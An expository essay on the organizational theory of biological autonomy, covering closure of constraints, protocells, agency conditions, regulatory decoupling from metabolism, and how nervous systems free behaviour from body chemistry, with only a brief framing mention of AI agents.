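# The Nervous System as a Control Layer Decoupled from Metabolism, and What It Implies for AI Agency

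## How organisms maintain themselves and act

An animal's nervous system controls its behaviour. The rest of the body builds the nervous system and supplies it with oxygen and glucose, but digestion and respiration do not determine from moment to moment which neurons fire or which way the animal turns. Some philosophers and theoretical biologists, many of them at the University of the Basque Country in San Sebastián, regard this partial independence as central to what a nervous system is. They see the nervous system as a control layer that metabolism, the chemistry by which an organism builds and powers itself, sustains but does not direct in detail. This raises the question of whether a controller could work without such a body at all, which matters for AI agents because they are controllers with no metabolism. These agents are programs, usually built on a large language model, that pursue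 a task over many steps by using tools and observing the results.

According to the organizational account, a body contributes much more than fuel, because function, norms and agency all come from the way a system's parts produce and maintain one another. Alvaro Moreno, Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Xabier Barandiaran developed much of this account in San Sebastián, and Matteo Mossio and Maël Montévil, in Paris, formally defined one of its main ideas. They drew on Immanuel Kant's description of organisms as self-organizing, and on the psychologist Jean Piaget, who observed that organisms are open to a flow of matter and energy but closed in their organization.

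### Constraints and closure

Bich (2024), in *Biological Organization*, starts from the fact that the components of living systems tend to degrade, and the systems last only because they extract energy and materials from their surroundings and use them for building and repair. A rock needs none of this because chemical bonds hold it together. A candle flame is closer to an organism, since it exists only while fuel and oxygen flow through it, but a candle-maker produces the wax and wick that direct the flow. An organism itself produces many of the structures that direct the flow through it. Bich calls a structure that directs a flow in this way a constraint.

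Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, define a constraint relative to a process that turns A into B over a characteristic time τ. A structure C is a constraint on that process if, at τ, the process goes differently with C than without it, and the features of C that make the difference stay unchanged. An enzyme meets both conditions because it speeds up a reaction that might otherwise take centuries and, although it changes while it binds the reacting molecules, returns to its initial form by the end. Blood vessels also meet them, since they carry oxygen close to every cell, whereas diffusion alone would spread it differently, and they keep their shape as the blood circulates. Over longer periods enzymes decay and new vessels grow, so an object can be a constraint at one timescale and the product of some other process at another.

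A constraint directs a process without fuelling it. Montévil and Mossio argue that the heart fits this definition even though it drives the blood. The energy comes from chemical stores in the heart's muscle cells, and each beat uses up part of those stores. The constraint is the heart's architecture, which channels the conversion of that energy into motion and remains more or less unchanged after each beat.

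Constraints decay, so something has to replace or repair them. Ribosomes, the molecular machines that assemble proteins, build enzymes by following strands of messenger RNA, without using up either the ribosomes or the strands. The enzyme is therefore a constraint that depends on other constraints. These dependences can loop back on themselves, so that every constraint in a set depends directly on at least one other member, and at least one other member depends on it. This is called closure of constraints. Montévil and Mossio also require that the set cannot be split into two separately closed sets, so that the definition picks out a single system.

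Many natural cycles fail this test. Water passes from sea to cloud to rain to river and back, but each stage is raw material for the next, and none stays intact while directing the production of another. The sun and the ground direct these changes, and the water cycle produces neither. An organism with closed constraints still needs matter and energy from outside, and it may rely on outside constraints that it does not produce.

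### A minimal cell

Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, works with a protocell, a simple precursor of the living cell, that runs on three reactions:

- A → B + W
- B → C + M
- C + F → 2A

F is food, W is waste and M is membrane material. A, B and C are metabolites, the internal chemicals that the cell converts into one another. One molecule of A turns into one molecule of B and a unit of waste. B then turns into C and a unit of membrane material, and C combines with a unit of food to make two molecules of A. Each full cycle therefore converts one unit of food into one extra molecule of A, one unit of waste and one unit of membrane material. The M molecules assemble themselves into an envelope around the reactions. The envelope keeps the reactions together and controls how fast food comes in.

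Suppose that B makes M too slowly. Membrane molecules constantly decay, so the cell loses them faster than it replaces them, and the membrane eventually bursts or disintegrates. A, B and C then drift apart, and the reactions that make new membrane stop. The slow reaction also does damage by supplying too little of the C that combines with food. The cell can also burst if food flows in too fast, and the cycle runs down if food flows in too slowly.

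As written, the three reactions are a cycle of transformations, and a sceptic could class them with the water cycle. The membrane already constrains the inflow of food, but to get a full closure of constraints, Barandiaran suggests in a note letting each metabolite also catalyse a reaction in which it is not an ingredient. A would speed up the production of C and M, B the production of A, and C the production of B. C would then depend on A, A on B, and B on C.

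Such a cell can fail gradually. Barandiaran tracks the amount of A at different food levels in a simplified mathematical model adapted from his earlier work with Matthew Egbert. When food is below about 4 in the model's units, A falls to zero whatever its starting amount, and the cell dies. Above that level, the model has a second stable state, in which a cell that starts with enough A can stay alive indefinitely. But even at a food level of 7, a badly depleted cell dies. Some cells are neither safe nor beyond rescue, and will die unless their food supply rises in time.

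Proponents of the account derive norms, standards that a process can meet or miss, from this kind of dependence. B can make membrane *too* slowly because the other components need it at a certain rate and would perish without it, and B would perish with them. Barandiaran, following Wayne Christensen and Mark Bickhard, says that the other parts "dynamically presuppose" this rate, and that the function of a part is to operate as the others presuppose. Barandiaran and Moreno (2008) point out in *Adaptivity* that a thermostat may correct a room's temperature towards 23 °C, but its existence does not depend on the room reaching that temperature, and its designer or user supplies the standard by which it works or malfunctions. A cell, by contrast, restores the state in which it can exist. This requirement is still conditional, since M has to form at a certain rate *if* the cell is to persist. Proponents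 answer that nobody outside the cell needs to supply this condition, because the cell's processes jointly bring about its persistence. One can accept all of this as biology and still doubt that a condition of persistence amounts to a standard in any richer sense.

### Constitutive and interactive processes

The protocell's chemistry produces its membrane, and the membrane controls what enters and leaves the cell. These are examples of constitutive and interactive processes, respectively. Constitutive processes, which Barandiaran and Moreno call "constructive", build and maintain the system, mainly through metabolism and development. Interactive processes change the system's surroundings, or its relation to them, in response to what the system detects. In the simplest cells, detection may be little more than a change in the membrane's permeability as internal concentrations change.

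Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez (2008), in *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models*, use ion transport to show that a cell's metabolism and its exchanges with its surroundings depend on each other. Ions are electrically charged atoms or molecules. If too many of them build up inside a cell, water flows in after them and the cell can burst. The cell therefore moves ions across its membrane against their concentration gradient, using energy and a chain of internal reactions that metabolism provides. Metabolism, in turn, can continue only while this transport keeps the cell intact and holds its concentrations in the range that its reactions need. Metabolism and exchange are two aspects of one organization, and in the simplest cells no separate part handles either. More complex organisms have dedicated parts for interaction, and these can become partly decoupled from the chemistry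 that produces them.

This account places more weight on exchange with the environment than its closest ancestor, the theory of autopoiesis, or "self-production", which the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela put forward in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components and physical boundary. The protocell fits this description well. But Maturana and Varela treat the environment mainly as a source of perturbations that the system has to compensate for. Barandiaran and Moreno object that a system far from equilibrium is "hungry" because it depends on a flow from its environment, without which there would be no system to perturb. They therefore count interaction as part of what constitutes the system, rather than adding it afterwards as Maturana and Varela do.

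Montévil and Mossio object on different grounds that the theory of autopoiesis leaves unclear what exactly forms the closed loop, and so offers no principled way to tell a cell from other causal cycles. Moreno and colleagues raise a further objection about nervous systems. Varela and Paul Bourgine described the nervous system as closed too, because it produces stable patterns of sensing and moving. This treats chemistry that makes its own components and neural activity that makes patterns as two instances of the same circular logic. Moreno and colleagues think that the structural differences between them may be crucial to autonomy, and that a definition that ignores these differences cannot explain how the chemistry and the neural activity are related.

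### Conditions for agency

Self-maintenance alone does not make an agent. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) proposes three conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient for agency.

Individuality requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings, rather than depend on an observer to do so. A desk with its lamp and papers is a "workplace" only for the person who uses it. On this view, robots are usually treated as units because their parts are mechanically connected and a designer finds their performance useful. A cell distinguishes itself from its surroundings by continually producing its parts and its boundary. Normativity requires a system to regulate its activity by norms that its own organization generates or sustains, including norms of social origin that an individual has made its own.

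Interactional asymmetry, the requirement that the system be the active source of the interaction, is harder to state. One might say that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and is still acting. One might look instead for statistical signs that changes in the system precede changes in its surroundings. For nearly the whole descent, however, a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it are in the same physical situation. The authors settle on a weaker idea, modulation, and express it in three equations:

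- dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
- dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
- Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations treat agent and environment alike. The last is asymmetric because the agent's own state changes some of the conditions, p, during a limited interval T. The diver's muscles, for example, replace solid ground with free fall, and gravity then produces the descent. The authors regard this characterization as incomplete, and the equations don't specify the purpose of the change, which the normativity condition addresses.

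Their test cases show how the conditions come apart:

| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Meets a norm of its own? | Agent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits it | No |
| Person with a Parkinsonian tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
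| Bacterium swimming towards nutrients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* alternates between swimming forward and tumbling at random. It compares the current concentration of nutrients with that of a little earlier and adjusts the rotation of its flagella so that, on balance, it drifts towards food. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, identifies a simpler candidate for action, a protocell whose membrane adjusts the intake of food and output of waste, though he grants that movement is easier to recognize as agency.

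Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that life is sufficient for agency, at least where conditions require an organism to regulate its interactions. The qualification allows for cases like *Buchnera aphidicola*, a bacterium that lives inside certain insects. It receives what it needs in an almost unchanging environment and has lost most of its adaptive machinery. A year earlier, Barandiaran and Moreno had classed it as alive but not as an interactive agent.

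Members of the school disagree about whether life is also necessary. *Defining Agency* requires a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and in which any process would run down if cut off from the rest (a condition known as precariousness). The network must also adjust its interactions with the environment in ways that help maintain some of its own processes. The paper deliberately leaves chemistry out of the definition, whereas Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno tie autonomy to metabolism. The network might instead consist of large-scale patterns of neural activity, of social habits, or of loops of sensing and moving, an idea that Barandiaran later developed under the name of sensorimotor autonomy. A system without a metabolism could therefore qualify as an agent, but skilful control would not be enough. Its own continued organization would have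 to be at risk in the interaction, and its actions would have to counter that risk.

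## What it means for a control system to be decoupled from metabolism

The protocell has no part whose only job is control, so when food runs short it can respond only through changes in the amounts of the chemicals that keep it going. *E. coli*, by contrast, steers with a set of proteins that neither digest food nor build the cell. Metabolism makes and powers these proteins but does not determine what they do from one moment to the next. In the organizational account, they form a regulatory subsystem, a dedicated part that detects changes and adjusts other processes in response. This subsystem is said to be dynamically decoupled from metabolism. Despite the term, it still depends on metabolism, and its proteins would soon decay if metabolism stopped.

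### Rates and constraints

Howard Pattee, a physicist turned theoretical biologist, laid the groundwork for this idea. In *How Does a Molecule Become a Message?*, Pattee (1969) asked how anyone can tell when there is communication in a living system. In *The Physics of Symbols*, Pattee (2001) took up a related question, raised by the statistician Karl Pearson in 1892, of what distinguishes living things from lifeless ones if both consist of particles in motion.

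Pattee thinks that the laws of motion alone cannot answer this question, because they give the rate at which a system's state changes, so the state at one moment fixes every later state. This leaves no room for alternatives, which a memory needs because it must be able to hold one record rather than another. Genes provide alternatives because different sequences have the same energy, so physical laws favour none of them. A sequence also stays the same whether a cell reads it quickly or slowly, so Pattee calls it rate-independent, in contrast to the rate-dependent chemistry it controls. *Symbols and dynamics in the brain* (Cariani, 2001) describes Pattee's symbols as discrete states that switch a process one way or another, and places them in neural mechanisms as well as in genetic codes.

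A stored sequence does nothing until some structure connects it to the chemistry. A rigid structure would not be enough, because it only removes possible movements. Pattee's candidates are flexible constraints, such as switches, latches and enzymes that change shape when another molecule binds to them. These restrict a process at each moment but keep several outcomes open. A car's wheels similarly stop it from sliding sideways but leave its destination to the steering, so a driver can still get into a parking space alongside by steering back and forth. Pattee calls such constraints "non-integrable" because their equations cannot be solved separately from the equations of the motion they constrain.

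Pattee treats the programmable computer as the extreme case of control by stored symbols. The program determines the order of the machine's states, while the power supply only drives it from one state to the next. A user can therefore describe the computer as if it were independent of physics. Pattee regards this independence as an illusion, since the machine still needs power, somewhere to shed its heat, and hardware that keeps its shape.

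A complete physical description would not contain any control. If someone described a controller and the thing it controls down to the last particle, the result would be one large system obeying physical laws, with no distinction between controller and controlled. Pattee concludes that talking about control requires this distinction, but that it does not divide the world into two kinds of thing. The San Sebastián school needs a firmer distinction, because if a cell has norms of its own, the line between regulator and regulated has to come from the cell's organization and not from a biologist's choice of description.

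### From stability to regulation

In *Biological regulation*, Bich, Mossio, Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno (2015) look for that line in how a cell's parts act on one another. They point out that biologists use the word "regulation" for almost any process by which an organism compensates for a change. The paper reserves the word for compensation by a dedicated subsystem. When a whole network absorbs a disturbance without one, the paper calls this dynamic stability.

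One example of dynamic stability is the chemoton, a hypothetical minimal cell devised by the Hungarian chemical engineer Tibor Gánti. It consists of three chemical cycles. One runs the metabolism, another copies a chain molecule called a template, and the third makes the membrane. Each cycle depends on materials that pass between them, so if nutrients become scarce, a slowdown in one cycle slows the others until the cell settles into a new balance. This response comes from the whole network rather than from any single part.

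Bich and colleagues, following Christensen, argue that this kind of response works badly in large networks. A change has to spread through many local interactions, which takes longer as the network grows, and the network may not reach a state that suits the disturbance. A dedicated subsystem can switch the network directly from one working state to another. It can also vary without disrupting the chemistry that keeps the cell alive, so new forms of control can evolve more easily.

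*Grounding cognition* later made a similar distinction between mechanisms that produce materials or activities and those that control other mechanisms. In *Organization needs organization*, control mechanisms act based on measurements of the organism and its surroundings. This is close to Pattee's view that measurement and control are inverse processes, because measurement turns a physical state into a record and control turns a record into a physical state.

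### Order without a change in supply

Stoichiometry is how much of each ingredient a reaction uses and how much of each product it yields. Bich and colleagues call a regulatory subsystem "stoichiometrically free" of the metabolism that makes it. They take the term from James Griesemer and Eörs Szathmáry, and it originally described chain molecules.

Suppose that a cell's metabolism supplies five units of X and five of Y, and that the cell strings them together into a chain of ten. The chain might run XXXXXYYYYY or XYXYXYXYXY. These and the other 250 possible orders all use the same materials, so metabolism determines the composition of the chain but not its sequence. If the sequence affects which other molecules bind to the chain, the chain's effects can vary even though the cell uses the same materials. The possible sequences are still limited, because a cell that runs out of Y can make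 only one, and in real molecules some units may not fit next to each other.

*A New Replicator* distinguishes three ways molecules can store information, which are by their quantity, by their relative proportions, and by a fixed arrangement such as a sequence. Metabolism sets the quantities and proportions, so only an arrangement can be decoupled from metabolism. *Two Different Template Replicators Coexisting in the Same Protocell* simulates a chemoton whose metabolism makes two kinds of unit, each of which forms its own kind of template. The two templates coexist even though they grow at different rates. Their proportions can vary, but their sequences can't, because each chain contains only one kind of unit. A variable sequence would require both kinds in the same chain.

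Bich and colleagues extend the term "free" from the order of units in a chain to the activity of a whole subsystem. They call the activity free when neither its trigger nor its operation depends on the concentration of the subsystem's main components. This is a considerable stretch, since a sequence is a fixed property and an activity is a process. In both cases, however, metabolism determines how much of a component there is, and the component's structure determines what it does.

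*E. coli* steers with the help of a protein called CheY. In its resting state, CheY binds to the receptors that detect chemicals outside the cell. When a change outside activates the receptors, CheY gains a phosphate group, which makes it bind less tightly to the receptors and more readily to the motor of a flagellum. Binding to the motor switches its rotation from counter-clockwise to clockwise, and the bacterium stops swimming forward and tumbles. The cell does this by changing the state of CheY it already has. The share of CheY that is activated rises and falls, but the cell does not have to make more of it.

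### Five conditions for regulation

Decoupling is only one of the conditions that Bich and colleagues set. In plain words, their conditions for regulation are:

1. The organism itself makes the regulatory subsystem.
2. The subsystem is decoupled from the processes that make it. It works on a different timescale, and the supply of materials does not fix its activity.
3. A specific change inside or outside the organism sets the subsystem off. A change in the amount of the subsystem's own components does not count.
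4. The subsystem's function is to switch the organism between different working states of its constitutive processes.
5. The new state copes with the change that set off the switch, so that the organism can survive a wider range of conditions.

The organism must make the subsystem, but it need not make every component. Bich and colleagues allow that early cells might have taken some components from their surroundings, provided that the cell assembled them into a working mechanism. The switch also need not be reversible. A bacterium can go back and forth between two sugars, but a cell in a developing embryo usually specializes permanently.

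A regulatory subsystem that meets these conditions exerts what Bich and colleagues call second-order control. An enzyme or a membrane exerts first-order control by directly constraining the flow of matter and energy, and the regulator changes how those constraints work. Steering fits the conditions somewhat loosely, since the receptors and CheY change how the bacterium moves, not how it digests food. Bich and colleagues include it by counting the flagella, along with metabolism, as part of what the subsystem regulates.

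The five conditions also define regulation strictly, because they require the new state to cope with the change. A mechanism that only ever did harm would not count as regulatory. Barandiaran and Moreno had earlier used the word more broadly. In their usage, an animal that holds its temperature at 42 °C by correcting every deviation is regulating it, even though that temperature harms the animal. They reserve "normative regulation" for control that follows the organism's own norms. The two usages are closer if the conditions describe what a mechanism generally contributes, since a mechanism that normally helps can still go wrong on a particular occasion.

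### Feedback inhibition and the lac operon

Many biologists would call feedback inhibition a textbook case of regulation. A series of enzymes converts a starting material into a product, N. N can switch off an enzyme early in the series by binding to it away from the site where it catalyzes its reaction. As N accumulates, it blocks more copies of the enzyme and production slows, then recovers as the cell uses N up.

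The cell makes this mechanism itself, and it helps keep the cell stable. Bich and colleagues nevertheless exclude it because it is not decoupled. Every quantity in the loop depends directly on the others. The amount of N determines how many copies of the enzyme are blocked, which determines how fast the series runs, which in turn determines the amount of N. The mechanism also usually changes the speed of the metabolism rather than switching the cell to a different one. Most importantly, no separate part does the regulating, since the enzyme that N switches off also does the metabolic work. Bich and colleagues call this a borderline case and class it as a sophisticated form of dynamic stability.

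The lac operon, which François Jacob and Jacques Monod described in 1961, does meet the conditions. It is a set of bacterial genes for three enzymes that process the sugar lactose. Glucose is a more efficient fuel, so making these enzymes is worthwhile only when lactose is present and glucose is absent. Two proteins control this by binding to DNA near the genes. The lac repressor blocks the genes until lactose causes it to detach. The other, CAP, helps the cell start reading the genes, but it binds only when a small signalling molecule called cAMP is plentiful, which happens only when glucose is absent.

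| Glucose | Lactose | Repressor | CAP | Lactose enzymes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present | Absent | Blocks the genes | Inactive | Not made |
| Present | Present | Lets go | Inactive | Hardly made |
| Absent | Present | Lets go | Active | Made |
| Absent | Absent | Blocks the genes | Active | Not made |

The bacterium makes all the parts of this mechanism. It has only about four copies of the repressor, and that number stays stable while the genes turn on and off. The repressor's shape determines where on the DNA it binds and which molecule makes it detach. The mechanism switches the bacterium from one fuel to another, which lets it feed where it might otherwise starve.

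Read strictly, however, a note by Bich and colleagues would exclude their own main example, the lac operon. They say that the input to a regulator can be neither the regulator's own concentration nor, directly, the concentration of metabolites, since regulation would then reduce to dynamic stability. But CAP responds to the concentration of cAMP, which is a product of the cell's own chemistry, and the cell consumes the lactose that releases the repressor, using the enzymes that the operon provides.

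A weaker rule would keep the example by allowing a regulator to respond to a concentration, as long as its response does not depend on how fast the cell makes the regulator. But this rule does not clearly exclude feedback inhibition, where N acts on enzymes the cell already has. Division of labour separates the two cases more reliably. The repressor digests no sugar and builds no part of the cell, so its binding can change without directly changing any metabolic reaction, and it affects only which enzymes the cell makes. The enzyme in feedback inhibition has no such separate role. If this is right, decoupling depends at least as much on having a dedicated regulator as on being independent of concentrations.

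### Four senses of decoupling

Writers use "decoupling" for at least four relations. Bich and colleagues, citing Pattee, define it as a difference in intrinsic rates and conclude that the activities of the two subsystems do not directly depend on each other. They then restate this as independence from concentrations. Barandiaran and Moreno add two more relations, one about energy and one about prediction. The four often occur together, but none guarantees the others.

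A difference in **timescale** is the easiest sign of decoupling to find, but also the weakest evidence for it. In feedback inhibition, N binds and releases an enzyme much faster than the cell can build a new one, yet concentrations govern the whole loop. In the chemoton, the template starts to copy itself only once its building blocks pass a threshold, so it can run out of sync with the other cycles. Gánti and the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo saw this as the beginnings of regulation. Bich and colleagues reply that it is only a delay, because the cell's response still comes from all three cycles together. A controller also doesn't have to be faster than what it controls. The lac operon works by getting the cell to build new enzymes, which takes longer than the reactions they speed up.

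**Freedom from concentrations** does not require a control system to run at a different speed from metabolism. A chain can grow exactly as fast as metabolism supplies its units, and the units can still be in any order. This freedom is a matter of degree, and a system can be free from some concentrations but not others. The lac repressor's activity, for example, depends on the amount of lactose but not on changes in the amount of repressor.

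Energy can power a signal without specifying the signal's effect. Barandiaran and Moreno give the example of two computers connected by a wire. The current carries the signal, but the effect on the receiving computer depends on the pattern of changes in the current, not on the energy it delivers. They make the same claim about the signals that neurons send to muscles, which supply their own energy for movement. Pattee made an earlier version of this point when he remarked that a computer's power supply does not select the computer's next state.

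A control system can have this separation of energy from effect and still depend on chemical concentrations. The level of cAMP determines whether CAP binds, but the energy for building the lactose enzymes comes from elsewhere in the cell. A system can also work without chemical signals but lack this separation, as a steam engine's governor does. The engine spins a pair of weights, which swing outwards as it speeds up and partly close the steam valve. The engine's motion therefore both drives the governor and determines its setting.

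Barandiaran and Moreno's remaining idea is that a layer is decoupled if its own earlier states and its interactions with the environment predict what it will do next better than the state of metabolism does. This criterion compares two models of a system and does not describe a mechanism, so a system can meet it for uninteresting reasons. For example, the amount of fat an animal carries today is the best predictor of how much it will carry tomorrow because fat changes slowly, even though fat is entirely a product of metabolism.

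A regulator can be decoupled in other ways and still fail the test of prediction. A biologist who wants to know whether the lac repressor is blocking its target genes would learn more by measuring lactose inside the cell than by studying what the repressor was doing an hour ago, because the repressor has almost no activity of its own from which to predict its future state. A nervous system does have such activity, so prediction is a much more informative test for nervous systems than for a bacterium's genetic switches.

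### A controller and its energy store

None of the four senses of decoupling depends on whether the controller benefits the system. In a small illustrative model with invented numbers, an organism has an energy store that starts at 100 units and loses 1 unit a minute. A fast controller switches feeding on and off in response to signs of food, and while feeding is on, the store gains 5 units a minute. If the store falls below 20, the organism fails, and the controller fails with it.

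If feeding is on for a fraction *f* of the time, the store changes on average by 5*f* − 1 units a minute. Feeding 20% of the time keeps the store level on average, because it adds the 1 unit a minute that the store loses. Feeding 10% of the time adds only half a unit a minute, so the store shrinks by half a unit a minute and takes 160 minutes to lose the 80 units that bring it down to 20. With no feeding, it would take 80 minutes.

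The store gives the controller a great deal of freedom over when to feed. Feeding 20% of the time means 12 seconds in every minute, which can be one stretch or twelve separate bursts. If the controller switches only at whole seconds, there are about 1.4 trillion ways to place those seconds, and the store ends the minute at the same level in every case. As with the chain of X and Y, the order can vary while the total stays fixed. But a controller that feeds for only 6 seconds a minute will destroy itself however skilfully it times them. Barandiaran and Moreno similarly describe the nervous system as locally decoupled from metabolism but globally coupled to it, because behaviour must eventually meet the needs of metabolism.

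Suppose an outside supply now holds the store at 100. The signs of food are the same as before, so the controller can switch feeding on and off in the same sequence. It is still fast, it runs on energy that does not dictate its pattern, and its own states predict what it will do. But the switching no longer affects its survival. It would survive even if it never fed, whereas before, feeding 10% of the time was too little. A controller that responded to the level of the store instead of signs of food would behave differently under the outside supply, but its behaviour would not affect its survival either.

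The controller can still regulate, since its switching would matter again as soon as someone removed the supply. This suggests that a regulator can keep its function through a period in which nothing depends on it. It is unclear how long such a period can last, given what *Buchnera* has lost over many generations inside its insect host.

The model also does not specify where the controller comes from. An engineer could have built it, installed it and replaced its worn parts. Such a controller might serve the organism well by keeping the store above 20 for years, but it would not be a biological regulator under the five conditions, because the organism would not produce it. In a bacterium, the energy that the regulator helps to secure is also used to make the regulator's own proteins. Decoupling lets a controller respond to something other than its own supply of materials, which regulation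 requires. But for the controller to count as a regulator, the system must also produce it, and its activity must help maintain that system.

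## How neurons free behaviour from the limits of body chemistry

*E. coli* is about two micrometres long, so a protein such as CheY can diffuse from a receptor to a flagellum in a fraction of a second. Diffusion is too slow to steer an animal a centimetre long. In *Agency in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Moreno and Etxeberria (2005) argue that as some groups that lived by moving grew larger, they developed the nervous system, a specialized system for sensing and moving whose operation became decoupled from metabolism.

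### Why chemical control fails in large bodies

Barandiaran and Moreno describe a bottleneck in the evolution of movement, caused partly by interference between chemical signals and metabolism. The signals share the cell's interior with the reactions that keep the cell alive, so a control network made of them can grow only so complex before it disrupts those reactions. In *Behavioral Adaptive Autonomy*, Barandiaran adds that metabolic reactions are too slow for the fast movements of a large body.

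Distance makes matters worse. A diffusing molecule moves by random collisions and often doubles back, so the time it needs grows with the square of the distance. A standard estimate is

t ≈ x²/2D

where x is the distance and D, the diffusion coefficient, measures how quickly the molecule spreads. The table takes D as 500 µm²/s, a reasonable round figure for a small molecule in water. For comparison, it also gives the time for a nerve signal travelling at 1 metre per second, which is a modest speed for a nerve.

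| Distance | Diffusion | Nerve signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 µm | 1 millisecond | 0.001 milliseconds |
| 10 µm | 0.1 seconds | 0.01 milliseconds |
| 100 µm | 10 seconds | 0.1 milliseconds |
| 1 mm | 1,000 seconds (17 minutes) | 1 millisecond |
| 1 cm | 100,000 seconds (28 hours) | 10 milliseconds |

Diffusion is fast enough for almost any purpose over a micrometre, but over a centimetre it takes ten million times as long as the nerve signal. Neurons still rely on diffusion at most synapses, the junctions where one cell passes a signal to another, but the gap is only about 20 nanometres wide. By the same estimate, a molecule crosses it in less than a microsecond.

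The bloodstream carries a hormone to distant organs far faster than diffusion would, but it also carries the hormone everywhere else, and every cell with a matching receptor can respond. Cells can also relay a signal, each releasing more of the chemical when it detects its neighbour's. If each step covers 10 µm in a tenth of a second, the signal crosses a millimetre in 10 seconds, compared with 17 minutes by diffusion alone. Crossing a centimetre would still take 100 seconds, too long for an animal that has to dodge a predator.

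A large body also has to coordinate its movements. *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism much bigger than a bacterium, swims by beating the cilia, or tiny hairs, that cover it. Diffusion would be too slow to coordinate them, so the cell uses electrical changes that travel through calcium channels in its membrane. Electrical signalling therefore does not require neurons. But Barandiaran and Moreno argue that this kind of conduction can support only a limited range of behaviour because it spreads evenly over a surface. A signal that reaches every part equally cannot make different parts do different things. Neurons have branches that reach particular cells, so one muscle can contract while its neighbour stays relaxed.

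### A swarm, a colony, a trap and a jellyfish

Multicellular organisms have evolved several ways to move without neurons. Under the organizational account, such a movement is an integrated action only if the whole organism is its source and its effects help to maintain the whole organism.

*Myxococcus xanthus* is a soil bacterium that hunts other microbes in swarms of around 100,000 cells. Each cell pulls itself along with filaments that grip the material around its neighbours. It responds only to its local chemistry and to signals from the cells it touches. The swarm advances through these local movements, and no cell specializes in sensing or steering. When food runs out, the cells stop swarming and build a mound that holds spores. They cannot hunt while maintaining this mound.

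*Volvox carteri*, a green alga, forms a sphere with about 2,000 swimming cells on its surface. Each cell has two flagella and responds to light by itself, and biologists know of no signals that pass directly between the cells. Their flagella beat in the same direction because the cells' positions and orientations were set as the embryo developed. The colony covers two or three metres an hour. It moves more precisely than the swarm does, but an adult cannot rearrange its cells to swim differently. The beating also brings in nutrients and washes away waste, which ties the colony's movement closely to its metabolism.

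Organisms without neurons can still move fast and use electrical signals, as the Venus flytrap shows. Its trap closes in about a tenth of a second. When an insect touches a hair inside the trap, it sets off an electrical change, and another touch within about 20 seconds takes the charge past a threshold. The signal then spreads across both lobes and the trap snaps shut, probably because water shifts between cells or cell walls loosen. But each trap works alone, so one can be digesting a fly while the next stands open. The plant responds to most changes in its surroundings by growing.

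A jellyfish has a mesh of neurons, called a nerve net, that coordinates its sheets of contractile cells. Arnellos and Keijzer (2019), in *Bodily Complexity*, describe how the jellyfish *Aglantha digitale* swims slowly and rhythmically to feed but can also escape quickly, because its escape circuit can override the one for ordinary swimming. Jellyfish neurons also release peptides, small protein-like molecules that help regulate digestion, growth and the ripening of eggs. On the organizational account, the jellyfish alone is therefore capable of integrated action, because one system coordinates its movements with each other and with the upkeep of its body.

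The contrast with the *Myxococcus* swarm is less sharp than this suggests, because large-scale coordination in the small jellyfish *Clytia* also arises from many local interactions. *Revisiting nerve nets* (Jokura and Jékely, 2026) reviews work on how *Clytia* folds in part of the edge of its bell to pass food to its mouth. The neurons responsible fire in local patches, and a simple model in which neurons excite only those nearby closely matches the recorded activity.

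If there is a principled difference, it lies in the dedicated layer of cells that carries the signals. In the jellyfish *Clytia*, the folding neurons are active when the bell folds and inactive when the animal swims, so it can switch between movements by changing which neurons fire. A *Myxococcus* swarm has no such layer. But the four cases don't show what neurons alone contribute, because a jellyfish also has a gut, contractile sheets and a body that develops to a regular plan.

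### From ion gradients to movement

Barandiaran and Moreno call the nervous system's independence from metabolism *hierarchical decoupling*, because metabolism builds and powers neurons but does not determine what they do. The way a neuron fires shows how this is possible.

A neuron keeps more sodium ions outside its membrane than inside, and more potassium ions inside than outside. Pumps in the membrane maintain these gradients, using energy from ATP, the molecule that powers most work in cells. Metabolism supplies this energy whether or not the neuron is signalling.

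Signals from other neurons or from sensory cells change the voltage across the membrane. If the change passes a threshold, channels open and sodium rushes in. Potassium then flows out and restores the voltage. This event, called a spike, lasts about a millisecond in many neurons and triggers the same event in the next stretch of membrane, so it travels along the cell. A spike uses only a tiny part of the stored gradient, so the pumps can make up the loss later and don't have to match the timing of the spikes.

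A spike is all or nothing, so a stronger input does not produce a bigger one, but the number and timing of spikes can vary. Suppose a neuron sends a muscle ten spikes in a second. If they are evenly spaced, the muscle may give ten small twitches. If all ten arrive within a tenth of a second, the twitches add up to one stronger contraction, even though the neuron uses about the same energy in both cases.

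When a spike reaches the end of a neuron, the neuron releases a neurotransmitter, a chemical that crosses the synapse and starts a chain of reactions in the muscle cell. The muscle cell then contracts using energy from its own ATP. Barandiaran and Moreno call this formal causation, because the form of the signal determines the effect, much as the shape of a key determines which lock it opens. They describe neural activity as informational for this reason, but they mean only that it passes on variation of the kind that information theory measures, not that spikes represent anything.

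The comparison with two wired computers implies that causation by pattern is not unique to living tissue. Unlike a nervous system, however, a computer network has no metabolism that builds it.

Barandiaran and Moreno identify loops between neurons as a further source of freedom. A neuron's output can return to it through other neurons, so the network can stay active without a new stimulus. Some spikes also release neuromodulators, chemicals that change how strongly neurons affect each other or how easily they fire. The network's activity can therefore change how its neurons respond later. They argue that this lets animal behaviour keep growing more complex where purely chemical control would reach a limit.

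### Two claims and a test

Hierarchical decoupling combines a claim about cells with a claim about the whole body. Barandiaran and Moreno say that neurons minimize the interference between their electrical signalling and their own metabolism. They also say that digestion, circulation and the other processes that maintain the body do not fully determine neural activity, which also depends on the network's own dynamics and on the animal's interactions with its surroundings.

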